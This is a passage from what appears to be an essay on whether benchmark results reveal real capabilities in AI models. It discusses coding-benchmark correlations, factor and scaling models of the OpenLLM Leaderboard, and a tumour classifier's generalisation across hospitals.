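The further training raised the SWE-bench score by 33 points, but the model got worse at three of the four other kinds of task, including repairing Django code. The ranking of the models without this training also depends on the task. Qwen3 scores more than three times as high as Qwen2.5-Coder on SWE-bench and more than twice as high on LiveCodeBench, but almost 17 points lower at completing methods.

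The seven trained models were also scored on four tests other than SWE-bench, and scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons. Seven of those falls came from two models that sometimes ignored the required format, and Harding and Sharadin would probably want to discard some of the misformatted outputs as non-attempts. The other five models had 11 falls and 9 rises. Their changes on these tests ranged from a loss of 9.8 points to a gain of 4.7, while their SWE-bench scores rose by between 17 and 33 points. Since each figure comes from a single run, the safest conclusion is that the training made little difference to other kinds of coding. It may have helped slightly with writing methods, where six of the seven models improved.

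These results are causal evidence against a single coding ability that grows as a whole. But the models had only 7 to 32 billion parameters, and their training was narrow. Shibaev and colleagues accept that clearly stronger models tend to be better at most coding tasks. An evaluator could reasonably use one ranking for models with ordinary, broad training and distrust it for a model whose developer was aiming at a particular benchmark.

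### Agreement among coding tests

Some coding tests rank models more similarly than others. Yu and colleagues list scores for ten finished models on three benchmarks. Calculated from these scores, the rank correlation is 0.96 between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has the same kind of task in nine programming languages. It is 0.83 between SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where models work at a command line. The model Kimi K2 ranks fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench.

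Older coding tests are much worse predictors. Yu and colleagues also compared the ten base models' scores on these simpler tests with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Test of the base model | What the model does | Rank correlation with later SWE-bench Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | writes short functions | −0.39 |
| MBPP | writes short functions | 0.09 |
| LiveCodeBench | solves self-contained problems | 0.46 |
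| CRUXEval-O | predicts a program's output | 0.76 |
| RepoBench | completes code using other files in the project | 0.83 |

The paper's explanation for the poor results is that scores on the simple tests were too close together to rank the models, with MBPP scores running only from 67% to 86%. This can't be the whole explanation, because RepoBench scores covered an even narrower range, from 73% to 83%, and gave the best forecast. The demands of the tasks probably matter too. Repairing a fault requires a programmer to follow code across several files and work out what it will do, and a test of short functions requires little of either. But there are only ten models here, and each developer finished its models in its own way.

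A test's scores can correlate highly with coding results even if the test doesn't measure coding. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 software questions from APTBench, a multiple-choice test for base models, and found that in 43% of them the official answer was wrong or not the only right one. Average scores on the software part still had a rank correlation of 0.88 with later SWE-bench results. Scores on the research part, which includes questions about citations, had a correlation of 0.90 with the same results. The most likely explanation is that stronger models do better on almost any test, even a badly made one, so evaluators need to check whether a coding test predicts coding results better than a non-coding test does.

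All these studies compare tests with other tests, and there is less evidence about real software work. The maintainers' verdicts on AI patches and Epoch AI's trial on its own work suggest that benchmark scores overstate how well models do real software work, but the rankings could still be right. For example, if maintainers rejected half of every model's passing patches, the models would stay in the same order.

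The order could change if maintainers care about something the tests don't measure. *COMPASS* (2025) graded programs by AI models for correctness, efficiency and code quality. The correlation between correctness and quality was −0.01 among programs by o4-mini-high, 0.07 among those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.36 among those by Claude Opus 4. For the first two models, then, correctness was almost no guide to quality. These figures compare programs by the same model, so they do not show whether the models that are correct most often also write the cleanest code.

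Most coding benchmarks record little besides whether code passes tests. Of the eight that Berndt and colleagues could analyse for this purpose, seven reported pass rates, and only two, FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas, also graded the work against a list of criteria such as how easy the code would be to maintain. Only two of the eight came with an explicit statement of the capability they were meant to measure. Berndt and colleagues point out that passing tests doesn't necessarily show that a model can understand what a client wants, design a system, review someone else's code or maintain it for years. Nobody can tell from pass rates alone whether a ranking based on them also predicts those abilities.

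### Neurons for Python and neurons for everything

Some researchers have looked for coding ability inside models. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) measured how active each neuron (a single unit of a network) was on each programming language and how much the model's performance depended on it, then checked the results by disabling neurons. It found some neurons specialised for one language and a separate "universal" set that was critical for writing code in general. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found specialised neurons for most languages in Llama 3.1, but not for Java or C#, which the model handled much like other languages.

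The experiment shows that models need the universal neurons for code, which is a weaker claim than a realist might make, that these neurons are the missing inner cause of coding skill. If a few neurons were responsible for closing brackets, disabling them would break every program without affecting the model's grasp of the problem. Researchers would also have to check what else the model had lost. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) concluded that success on HumanEval and MBPP depends on many abilities at once, so damage to one of them, such as deductive reasoning, could easily look like damage to coding.

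Finding that the ability is spread throughout a model would not show that it is unreal either. In the invented table, the description with a ranking takes 2,571 bits whether a hundred neurons or all of them produce the passes. Conversely, a model's separate component for code could work so erratically that no ranking predicted its results.

Programming languages are a real case where inner structure and behaviour differ. *M2G-Eval* (2025) found that models' scores were strongly and positively correlated for nearly all pairs of 18 languages. Someone who knows how models rank in Python can therefore guess well how they rank in most other languages, even if a model has special neurons for Python. The paper takes the correlations as a sign that models learn shared programming concepts. That may be so, but the same correlations would appear if some models were simply better than others at everything.

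A more useful experiment would connect the universal neurons with the pattern in the results by weakening them gradually and recording which tasks the model begins to fail. If the neurons produce whatever the ranking describes, the model should fall in the ranking, failing harder tasks first, and its results in other subjects should stay about the same. If it failed easy and hard tasks at random, the neurons would be necessary for coding but would not explain why one model codes better than another.

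### When to split coding into narrower skills

Suppose someone proposes that the 100 tasks in the invented table need two different skills, and ranks the 40 models separately for each skill. The second ranking adds 159 bits to the description, while the places of the tasks take as many bits as before. The split shortens the description if it reduces the exceptions from 10% to less than about 8.8%.

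This assumes that the receiver can tell which skill each task needs, for example from its programming language. If someone sorted the tasks into two groups by looking at the results, the receiver also needs a label for each task, and together the labels can take another 100 bits. The exceptions must then fall to about 8.1%. Counting the labels as part of the description makes it harder to present a chance pattern as a skill.

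In a big table, however, even a tiny improvement can justify an extra ranking. With 1,000 tasks there are 40,000 results, but a ranking of 40 models still takes 159 bits, so a visible division of the tasks is worth making if it reduces the exceptions from 10% to just under 9.9%. Evaluators could end up with dozens of "skills" that hardly affect anyone's predictions, so they should ask how much a split helps, and whether it helps with new tasks and new models. The best evidence would be correctly predicting a reversal, for instance that one model will beat another at repairing code and lose to it at completing code, on tasks that neither has seen.

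On present evidence, splitting coding skill by programming language would gain little. The case for splitting it by kind of task is stronger. *DevBench* (2026) compared six kinds of task and found rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.74. Models that were good at recognising patterns in code also tended to be good at understanding its purpose, but this was a very poor guide to how well they used programming interfaces, the commands through which one program calls on another. The study covered only nine models and counted each one six times, once for each language, so the evidence is weaker than its 54 data points suggest.

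Training experiments provide another reason for a split. Shibaev and colleagues trained two models on each of their three kinds of Django task. All six trained models improved at the kind they had trained on, but scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons on other kinds. The smaller model's success at repairing methods rose from 17.8% to 41.0% after training on repairs, while its other scores changed by less than three points. Repairing methods therefore looks like a separate skill, but the training tasks had the same layout as the test tasks, so the model may partly have learned to handle that layout. Testing it on repairs in an unfamiliar format would help show how much of the gain came from the layout.

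Many existing benchmarks would be hard to use for such tests because they don't record enough about their tasks. Berndt and colleagues examined the records of seven benchmarks. Four listed each task's programming language, and only two indicated its difficulty. The categories also differed between benchmarks, so an evaluator who found a separate repair skill in one would have trouble looking for it in another.

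Coding skill can still be real if it splits successfully into narrower skills, such as code repair, because the broad and narrow patterns can both pass the test. An evaluator who knows that the next job is a repair should use the ranking for repairs. If the evaluator knows only that the job involves code, a general coding ranking is still better than none.

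## Three statistical models of one leaderboard

Researchers can rank AI models on a skill as a whole or separately on the narrower skills that make it up. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public leaderboard whose results let them compare such descriptions on thousands of models. Ryan Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses those results to compare a description based on hidden abilities, one from research on model size, and one that combines the two.

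### The data

The second version of the OpenLLM Leaderboard tested 4,576 openly available language models on six benchmarks before it closed in March 2025. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Kearns used only one of the benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, which collects tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. In the "Snarks" subtask, a model has to spot sarcasm, and in "Geometric shapes" it has to name the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. After leaving out incomplete results, Kearns had a table of 4,395 models and 19 subtasks, or 83,505 scores.

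Every question is multiple choice, and the leaderboard treats the letter that a model gives the highest probability as the model's answer. A model therefore can't fail by refusing, but it also can't work through a problem in writing.

Models that do well on one subtask tend to do well on others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. Larger models also tend to do better. But after subtracting the score predicted from each model's size, Kearns still found an average correlation of 0.48, so parameter count explains only part of the correlation.

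### Hidden abilities, size, or both

The latent factor model comes from psychology. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied it to 29 language models and 27 tasks, and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A factor is a hidden quantity that helps to explain several scores at once. With two factors, the score of model j on subtask i is

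B<sub>ij</sub> = L<sub>i1</sub>F<sub>1j</sub> + L<sub>i2</sub>F<sub>2j</sub> + E<sub>ij</sub>.

F<sub>1j</sub> and F<sub>2j</sub> measure how much of each factor model j has. The loadings, L<sub>i1</sub> and L<sub>i2</sub>, measure how much subtask i depends on each factor. E<sub>ij</sub> is what the factors don't explain, such as the effect of an oddly worded instruction. Kearns used five factors because about five patterns in the table were stronger than those found in random tables of the same size.

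A scaling law instead predicts performance from the resources that went into a model. The simplest one in the thesis uses only n<sub>j</sub>, the number of parameters in model j:

B<sub>ij</sub> = c<sub>i</sub> + (1 − c<sub>i</sub>) / (1 + exp[−α<sub>i</sub>(log n<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>i</sub>)]).

Here c<sub>i</sub> is the score a model would get by guessing, β<sub>i</sub> is the log size at which models get halfway from guessing to a perfect score, and α<sub>i</sub> controls how steeply scores rise around that point. Suppose a subtask has four options, α<sub>i</sub> is 1 and the halfway size is 10 billion parameters. A model of that size scores 62.5%, one ten times larger scores 93%, and one ten times smaller scores 32%.

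Models of the same size can differ greatly in their training, so Ruan and colleagues proposed "observational" scaling laws in 2024. These replace size with a short list of capability scores, s<sub>j</sub>, calculated from the model's results on other tests:

B<sub>ij</sub> ≈ σ(b<sub>i</sub> · s<sub>j</sub> + a<sub>i</sub>), where s<sub>j</sub> ≈ t<sub>f</sub> log C<sub>j</sub> + v<sub>f</sub>.

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) is an S-shaped curve, and a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are constants for each subtask. C<sub>j</sub> is the amount of computation used to train the model, and t<sub>f</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are constants for its family, f, such as Llama 3. The capability scores come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test results that varies most between models, then the one that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Unlike factor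 analysis, it has no error term, so the quirks of a single test can end up in the capability scores.

The structured capabilities model, Kearns's own proposal, combines the two approaches. Written out for each capability k, it has two steps:

F<sub>kj</sub> = w<sub>k</sub> log n<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>kj</sub>

B′<sub>ij</sub> = L<sub>i1</sub>F<sub>1j</sub> + … + L<sub>i5</sub>F<sub>5j</sub> + E<sub>ij</sub>

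In the first step, w<sub>k</sub> is the rate at which capability k grows with size, and ε<sub>kj</sub> is how far model j is above or below the level expected for its size. The second step is the factor model again, but with rescaled scores:

B′<sub>ij</sub> = β<sub>i</sub> + (1/α<sub>i</sub>) log[(B<sub>ij</sub> − c<sub>i</sub>) / (1 − B<sub>ij</sub>)].

Rescaling undoes the S-shaped curve, so on a four-option subtask, an improvement from 90% to 95% counts nearly three times as much as one from 60% to 65%. The two error terms allow models of the same size to have different capabilities, and models with the same capabilities to get different scores.

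### Which description is shorter?

Kearns compared factor models with and without size using two standard measures, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = 2d − 2 ln ℓ

BIC = d ln m − 2 ln ℓ

Here d is how many numbers a description has to estimate, m is how many models are in the data, and ℓ is the highest probability the description can give to the observed scores. Both criteria penalise complexity, and lower values are better. On the rescaled scores, the results were:

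| Measure | Factors without size | Factors with size (structured capabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |
| RMSEA, error in reproducing correlations (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |

The BIC is closely related to description length, and dividing it by 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, converts it to bits. An outcome with probability p takes −log<sub>2</sub> p bits to record, so the term containing ℓ becomes the number of bits needed to record the scores once the receiver has the description. The other term becomes roughly the number of bits needed to state the description's own numbers. Adding size requires five more numbers, one for each capability, at about 6 bits each. These numbers add about 30 bits to the description but shorten the record of the scores by about 2,385 bits, so the total falls by about 2,355 bits.

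That saving is only about half a bit per model, and it assumes the receiver already knows each model's size. Stating whether a model is in the larger or smaller half of the list takes one bit, so a sender who also had to transmit the sizes would use fewer bits by leaving them out. Treating the sizes as known is reasonable because the leaderboard publishes them, but the saving shows only that size is worth using when it is already available.

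The calculation also treats the models as independent, although many people submit slightly altered versions of the same model. Ilić and Gignac, who studied the leaderboard earlier, kept only 591 of 3,862 models after removing redundant ones. If the same proportion of Kearns's models carried independent information, the saving would fall to around 340 bits, but size would still be worth including.

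The RMSEA, which measures how well a description reproduces the correlations in the data, is slightly better for the description without size. The description with size also has to reproduce the correlation between size and each of the 19 subtasks, using only five extra numbers. Its slightly worse result suggests that size affects some subtasks other than through the five capabilities.

### Predicting a missing subtask

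A short description of 19 subtasks may be no help with a twentieth. Kearns tested this by leaving out one subtask at a time and estimating each model's capabilities from the other 18. The lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask served to work out how it depended on those capabilities, and the task was then to predict the highest 20%. The average squared errors, measured on the rescaled scores, were:

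| Description | Lowest 80% of scores (fitted) | Highest 20% (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling law | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

Both capability descriptions predicted better than size alone on all 19 subtasks. A model's results on other puzzles therefore predict its result on a new puzzle much better than its parameter count does. This is good evidence for a projectible pattern of some kind.

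The two capability descriptions are much closer in accuracy. Structured capabilities had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but a fair coin tossed 19 times would come up heads at least 12 times about 18% of the time. Kearns found no statistically significant difference between the two (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap in average error comes from one subtask, "Temporal sequences", and without it the averages are 0.89 and 0.99.

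Even a clear win would have been hard to interpret, because the structured model used rescaled scores and had an error term, while the principal components came from raw scores and had none. Kearns also did not run this test on the factor model without size. Including size improved compression, but it may not improve prediction.

A pattern can be good at compressing scores but bad at predicting new ones. On "Web of lies", the structured model's error was 0.477 for the lowest 80% of scores, which were used to fit it, but 4.835 for the highest 20%. Five principal components reproduce as much of the variation in the fitted scores as any five weighted sums can, yet they predicted no better than the structured model's factors, which treat some of that variation as error.

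The reverse can happen when there is little data. In the invented coding table, a separate coding ranking that reduced errors from 11% to 10% would have saved fewer bits than it took to encode the ranking. It could still have made slightly better predictions on every new coding task.

### What the capabilities are

Three of the five capabilities account for 91% of the variation that the subtasks share. The first matters most for counting objects, reading simple tables, working out dates and recommending films. The second matters most for sarcasm, humorous names and judgements about causes, and to a lesser extent for logical deduction. The third matters most for tracking events and for tracking objects that change places. Kearns found that each capability starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before, and that the third appears mostly in the largest models.

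The third capability is easy to interpret because its subtasks all require a model to keep track of changes over several steps. The first is harder to name, since recommending films has little obvious connection with counting. Kearns interpreted the capabilities after seeing the loadings, which makes it easy to find a theme. A stricter test would be to give people the descriptions of the capabilities and ask them which ones a new subtask needs before calculating its loadings.

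Kearns's main theoretical argument is that leaving size out of the description produces a false general ability. When the factor model used raw scores and ignored size, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. That factor correlated with size, and Kearns concluded that it was only a stand-in for size. However, the factor model that used rescaled scores and still ignored size found nearly the same three capabilities as the structured model, so rescaling alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. Size also accounts for 55% of the variation in the second of these capabilities, compared with 47% of the variation in the factor that Kearns rejected.

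The data may also be unable to settle whether a general ability exists. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* that different sets of factors can fit the same scores equally well. Suppose a is a model's skill at counting and b is its skill at detecting sarcasm. One subtask depends on 0.8a + 0.2b, and another on 0.2a + 0.8b. If g is the average of a and b, and h is half the difference between them, the same two subtasks depend on g + 0.6h and g − 0.6h. We can therefore describe the same scores using either two separate skills or a general ability that both subtasks need equally, plus a leaning towards one kind of task.

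Like Davidson's temperature scales, these descriptions make identical predictions, so neither compression nor held-out subtasks can decide between them. Researchers choose between them by convention. For example, Cai and colleagues pick one benchmark for each skill and assume that it measures only that skill. This makes the skills easier to interpret, but their names then depend partly on which benchmarks the researchers picked.

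### Other descriptions of the same leaderboard

Ladyman and Ross's stricter definition requires that no simpler pattern do the same job, and beating two rivals can't establish that. Other researchers had already connected size with hidden skills. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, used 12 benchmarks from both versions of the leaderboard and described skill k in a model from family i as

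θ<sub>ik</sub> = α<sub>ik</sub> + β<sub>k1</sub> log s + β<sub>k2</sub> log t + β<sub>k3</sub> log s log t.

Here s is the number of parameters and t is the amount of training text. The β terms describe how skill k responds to these resources, and α<sub>ik</sub> is how efficiently the family turns them into that skill. Maia Polo and colleagues got the best predictions with three skills, which they named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. They acknowledge that the names are subjective, and that their interpretation of instruction following no longer holds if they allow a fourth skill.

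Cai and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, fitted a similar description to 285 models and used the AIC to choose four skills. One of the four is whatever BIG-Bench Hard measures, which Kearns divides into several skills. The broad pattern and the narrower ones can both be real, as with coding skill.

Cai and colleagues also tested their description on models they had not used to fit it, usually larger models from families whose smaller models they had used. They gave each predicted score a range that should contain the true score 95% of the time, and nearly all the ranges contained it. This test is more useful than Kearns's for judging how well a new model's scores can be predicted, because Kearns predicted scores on a new subtask for models that had already taken the other 18.

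Their results also show a gap in Kearns's description, which includes model size but not the amount of training text. In their estimates, mathematical skill depends more on the amount of text, and common-sense reasoning depends more on size. If larger models also tend to train on more text, part of the apparent effect of size in a description that omits text will be due to the text.

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) described over 1,500 models from the leaderboard in another way. They controlled for each model's base model, since models that share a base tend to get similar scores. The remaining variation in scores fitted a chain in which general problem-solving influences instruction following, which in turn influences mathematical reasoning.

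### Different models, tests and periods

The number of capabilities also depends on the tests and models researchers use. Kearns arrived at five factors through a comparison with random data, but the same kind of comparison supported only one factor in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component accounts for 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight skills and found that only one, a mixture of truthfulness and instruction following, was noticeably correlated with model size, so it is hard to treat hidden skills in general as stand-ins for size.

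A capability can also be missing from such a list even though every model has it. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that researchers can't detect a dimension of capability if no benchmark tests it or if the models hardly differ in it. If all 4,395 models were equally good at spelling, no spelling factor would appear. Factor analysis describes differences between models, so it can't list everything that any one model can do.

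The leaderboard's creators closed it because its benchmarks did not assess models' improving ability to reason and act as agents. Kearns's capabilities may therefore not carry over to current models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a newer study with a similar design, examines benchmarks of economically useful work for frontier models. It finds that structural tests, which are based on how scores fit together, and predictive tests give different results about whether these benchmarks are valid. An evaluator who used only one kind of test could therefore misjudge a benchmark's validity.

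None of these descriptions identifies a cause inside a model, and similar descriptions can imply different effects of changing a model. Maia Polo and colleagues concluded that training models to follow instructions had a moderate negative effect on reasoning. Cai and colleagues, using many of the same benchmarks, found that it made little difference to most other skills and might help slightly with mathematics. Researchers could test this directly by giving several base models the same instruction training and measuring their reasoning before and after.

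## A tumour classifier moved to a second hospital

The missing subtask whose scores Kearns predicted came from the same leaderboard as the other 18. Evaluators often hold back test items in a similar way and treat success on them as a sign that a model has learned something general. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) use Dennett's real patterns to ask what a correct answer to an unseen item shows. Their main example is a network that detects cancer.

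Their real patterns are patterns in the inputs, such as the features that distinguish tumours from healthy tissue in an image. A capability would be a pattern in the model's own behaviour, such as its labelling nearly every image correctly. How far that pattern extends depends on which patterns in the inputs the model relies on. A network that relies on the shapes of cells may keep giving correct answers at a new hospital, while one that relies on the shade of the local dye probably won't, even if its record so far is just as good.

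### Two Dutch hospitals

The images show lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, and the task is to detect cancer that has spread there. Hospitals stain thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible, then scan the slides. Pizzochero and Ratti used small square patches of these scans. Pathologists had marked the tumours, so every patch had a correct label, and half the patches from each hospital showed tumour. The researchers trained a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, from random starting values so that it could learn only from these patches.

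The classifier was trained on eight of the ten slides from Radboud University Medical Center (RUMC), then tested on the other two and on all 34,904 patches from Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital (CWZ), which stains its slides differently. Over five runs, its average AUC was 0.98 on the unseen RUMC slides and 0.94 on the CWZ patches.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen tumour patch a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect network gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. AUC depends only on how the network ranks the patches, so if a darker dye raised every patch's score by the same amount, the AUC would not change. But many healthy patches would cross the threshold for reporting a tumour, and doctors would get a lot of false alarms.

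Other networks have done worse on these images, which come from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a network trained on patches from three hospitals that correctly labelled 96.6% of unseen patches from those hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from two new ones. One of the new sets has 34,904 patches, so it is probably the CWZ set. Training may explain part of the difference, because Pizzochero and Ratti randomly varied the brightness and colour of their training patches, which makes a network less likely to rely on a particular dye.

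A network's accuracy at a new hospital also depends partly on chance. *WILDS* trained one type of network ten times, changing only the random seed, and found that accuracy at a new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared many kinds of network on the same data. Those with 95% accuracy on patches from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) froze a network and retrained only its final step, which turns internal features into a label, and still got widely varying results. The good result at CWZ is therefore not typical of networks that do well on familiar slides.

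### Prediction and accommodation

In machine learning, any output counts as a "prediction", but philosophers of science use the word more strictly. A theory accommodates a fact if someone built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if it fits without being built to. General relativity predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight. If Einstein had adjusted the theory to produce the observed bending, the agreement would have been less impressive.

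Pizzochero and Ratti adapt this distinction to networks. Training selects one setting of a network's parameters from all the possible ones. A correct answer is an accommodation if training selected the network to give that answer to that input, and a prediction if it did not. Every correct answer about an unseen patch might then seem to be a prediction. They disagree, because they think training selects for patterns rather than for individual answers, and an unseen patch can contain the same patterns as the training patches. They divide the patterns at each hospital into two parts:

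RUMC patterns = patterns specific to RUMC + shared tumour patterns

CWZ patterns = patterns specific to CWZ + shared tumour patterns

An unseen RUMC patch contains only patterns that training selected for, so a correct answer about it counts as pure accommodation. A CWZ patch also contains unfamiliar patterns, so a correct answer there is partly prediction. A correct answer would be pure prediction only if the input shared no patterns with the training data, and then it would be luck.

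The researchers infer this division from the AUCs and have not identified the patterns. The network did nearly as well at CWZ, so something it had learned at RUMC must have carried over. Some of it may have been unrelated to tumour biology, since both hospitals use the same type of stain and may share other practices.

### Distance from the training data

To estimate how much of an answer is prediction, Pizzochero and Ratti measure how far the input is from the training data. Just before its final step, the network represents each patch as a list of 512 numbers, and patches that it treats alike have similar lists. After scaling every list to length 1, they define the prediction score as

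S = (average distance to the k nearest training patches) / √2.

None of the numbers is negative, so two lists can be at most √2 apart and S runs from 0 to 1. With k set to 10, the median score at CWZ was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. If we picture the lists as arrows, these scores correspond to angles of about 9 and 15 degrees, out of a possible 90. Nine in ten correct answers scored below 0.21, and none scored above 0.36. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most correct answers are closer to accommodation than to prediction, and that the answers furthest from the training data are the most likely to be wrong.

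The figures come from a single network, but they suggest that distance is a useful warning of error. The network was also less confident in correct answers with higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.85). This adds little evidence, because the network calculates its confidence from the same 512 numbers.

The case for accommodation is weaker, because the score measures distance in the network's own representation. A network that had learned to ignore the dye and respond only to tumours would place CWZ patches among the RUMC ones, so its scores would be low because it had generalised well. With k at 1,000, the median score for correct answers was 0.18 on unseen RUMC patches and 0.19 at CWZ. Pizzochero and Ratti take this similarity as further evidence that the CWZ answers are mostly accommodation. But the score was supposed to reflect how much of each patch is unfamiliar, and it barely changes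 between hospitals.

The score also doesn't show why two patches are neighbours. They might both show tumour, or they might have the same dye. A different measure, the robustness index, captures how far biological features, rather than signs of the hospital, determine which images are neighbours (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) applied the index to ten foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to particular tasks. All ten strongly represented the hospital, and the hospital was easier to predict from a model's representation than the type of cancer was. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later study of 20 models found that those with more training data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust.

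Pizzochero and Ratti expected readers to object that their network is a toy, so they also tested ESM-2, a model with 650 million parameters that Meta trained on protein sequences. They took 300 proteins added to a database in 2026, five years after the training data ended, hid 15% of the amino acids in each, and had the model fill them in. The 5,583 correct answers had a median score of 0.17 with k at 10, measured against a sample of 10,000 older sequences. Using the full training set could only have lowered the median.

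This suggests that new database entries mostly resemble old ones, as expected, since most new proteins are relatives of known ones. It is weaker evidence about individual answers, because easy and hard gaps in the same protein share one score. We also need something to compare 0.17 with, such as the score of a protein with shuffled amino acids.

### Is every generalisation a kind of memory?

If a correct answer counts as accommodation whenever it relies on familiar patterns, then accommodation seems to cover nearly everything a model can reliably do. But accommodation is not the same as memory. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a network that learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 110 + 5 gives 2. Freeborn trained the network on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.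 At first it got nearly all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. Much later in training, its accuracy on the rest rose sharply to nearly 100%, and an analysis of its outputs showed that they had come to depend on the sum of the two numbers.

The unseen pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so Pizzochero and Ratti would have to call these correct answers pure accommodation. But the network had learned a rule and could not have produced the answers from memory alone. Their conclusion is therefore less deflating than it sounds. By their definition, pure prediction could succeed only by luck, so no network can do it reliably.

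Even general relativity might seem to fail this standard, since the bending of starlight depends on gravitational structure already present in Einstein's data. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that the theory also had to satisfy principles about gravity, such as the equivalence principle, and that part of what it implies about starlight follows from those principles. They argue that the constraints on a network are generic and don't come from knowledge of the subject, citing Ratti, Ladyman and Termine (2026) in *The Modelling Structure of AI-Based Science*.

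This difference is real but a matter of degree, because researchers often build knowledge of a subject into a network. Freeborn trained one system on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars and restricted it to elliptical orbits. It produced an orbital period of 687.05 days, very close to the modern figure of 687. Varying the colours of tissue patches during training also builds in pathologists' knowledge that the shade of the dye does not make tissue cancerous. By the standard that Pizzochero and Ratti apply to Einstein, answers that depend on such knowledge are partly predictions.

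They also hold that successes far from the training data are unlikely and hard to tell from luck. A model trained on records of Othello games is a counterexample. Researchers found where the model represented the board and altered that representation, sometimes to positions that no legal game can reach. According to Freeborn, the model then predicted moves consistent with what would be legal on the altered board. The positions were unlike anything in training, but the rules still applied to them, so an input can be far from the training data and still contain a pattern the model has learned.

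The argument also matters to realists, who often say that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. Rowbottom and colleagues have extended this reasoning to machine learning. Pizzochero and Ratti object that an accommodated success is no miracle, because training explains it. The objection is good if the realist appeals only to the unseen RUMC slides, since a network that relied on RUMC's dye would do just as well on them. It is less convincing for CWZ, because training explains how the network learned the shared patterns, but the network succeeds at CWZ because those patterns are also present there.

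### Compressing the wrong thing

A network that relies on the dye has also found a real pattern, since the dye helps to describe the training data. On Freeborn's account of understanding, which is designed to deal with such cases, a system understands a thing if it contains a model that tracks real regularities in the thing, has a stable connection to it and supports reliable predictions. Compression is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding. A memorised list fails because it gets longer with every example. A shortcut, such as relying on the background of an image, does compress the data but captures the wrong regularity.

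Freeborn proposes detecting shortcuts by changing features that should not matter and checking whether the answers stay the same. For tissue patches, this could mean changing the dye and leaving the cells alone. To use the test, we need to know which features are irrelevant, and Freeborn accepts that their irrelevance depends on what we want the model to do.

Freeborn expects most networks to pass for some changes and fail for others, because they tend to learn many local regularities rather than a few general principles. This is the "fractured understanding hypothesis". It would explain why a network can work at one new hospital and fail at the next. If the hypothesis is right, success at one new hospital is weak evidence that the network will work everywhere.

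*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) also separates understanding from compression. It defines understanding as having a mental model of how a subject's parts are related, which makes it possible to predict the subject and therefore to compress data about it. Kepler compressed Brahe's records by finding the laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could compress the same records by rewriting them in shorthand, but this would use patterns in the notation rather than in the planets' motion, so it would not help anyone find Venus next year.

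Queloz and Beckmann express the aim of understanding as minimising

L(D<sub>future</sub> | M) + λL(M).

This is the description-length formula with future data in place of past data, and λ controls how much simplicity counts. Nobody has future data, so learners have to use past data instead. Mentioning RUMC's dye may shorten a description of past patches but not of patches from elsewhere.

They also point out that a student can get a perfect exam mark without understanding the subject. Teachers therefore ask students to explain a principle or solve an unfamiliar problem. Queloz and Beckmann limit their claim about the reliability of such checks to humans. A good explanation is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a language model, which was trained on a vast number of people's explanations.

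### Two descriptions with the same score

Suppose a network labels 95% of unseen patches correctly at the hospital where it was trained. A broad description of its capability is that it recognises tumours with 95% accuracy at any hospital. A narrow description gives the same figure but covers only the training hospital, so right and wrong answers at other hospitals are treated as equally likely. The table shows how many bits it takes to record which of 1,000 answers were right under each description.

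| Where the patches come from | Actual accuracy | Broad description | Narrow description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 95% | 286 | 286 |
| New hospital | 95% | 286 | 1,000 |
| New hospital | 78% | 1,009 | 1,000 |
| New hospital | 50% | 2,198 | 1,000 |

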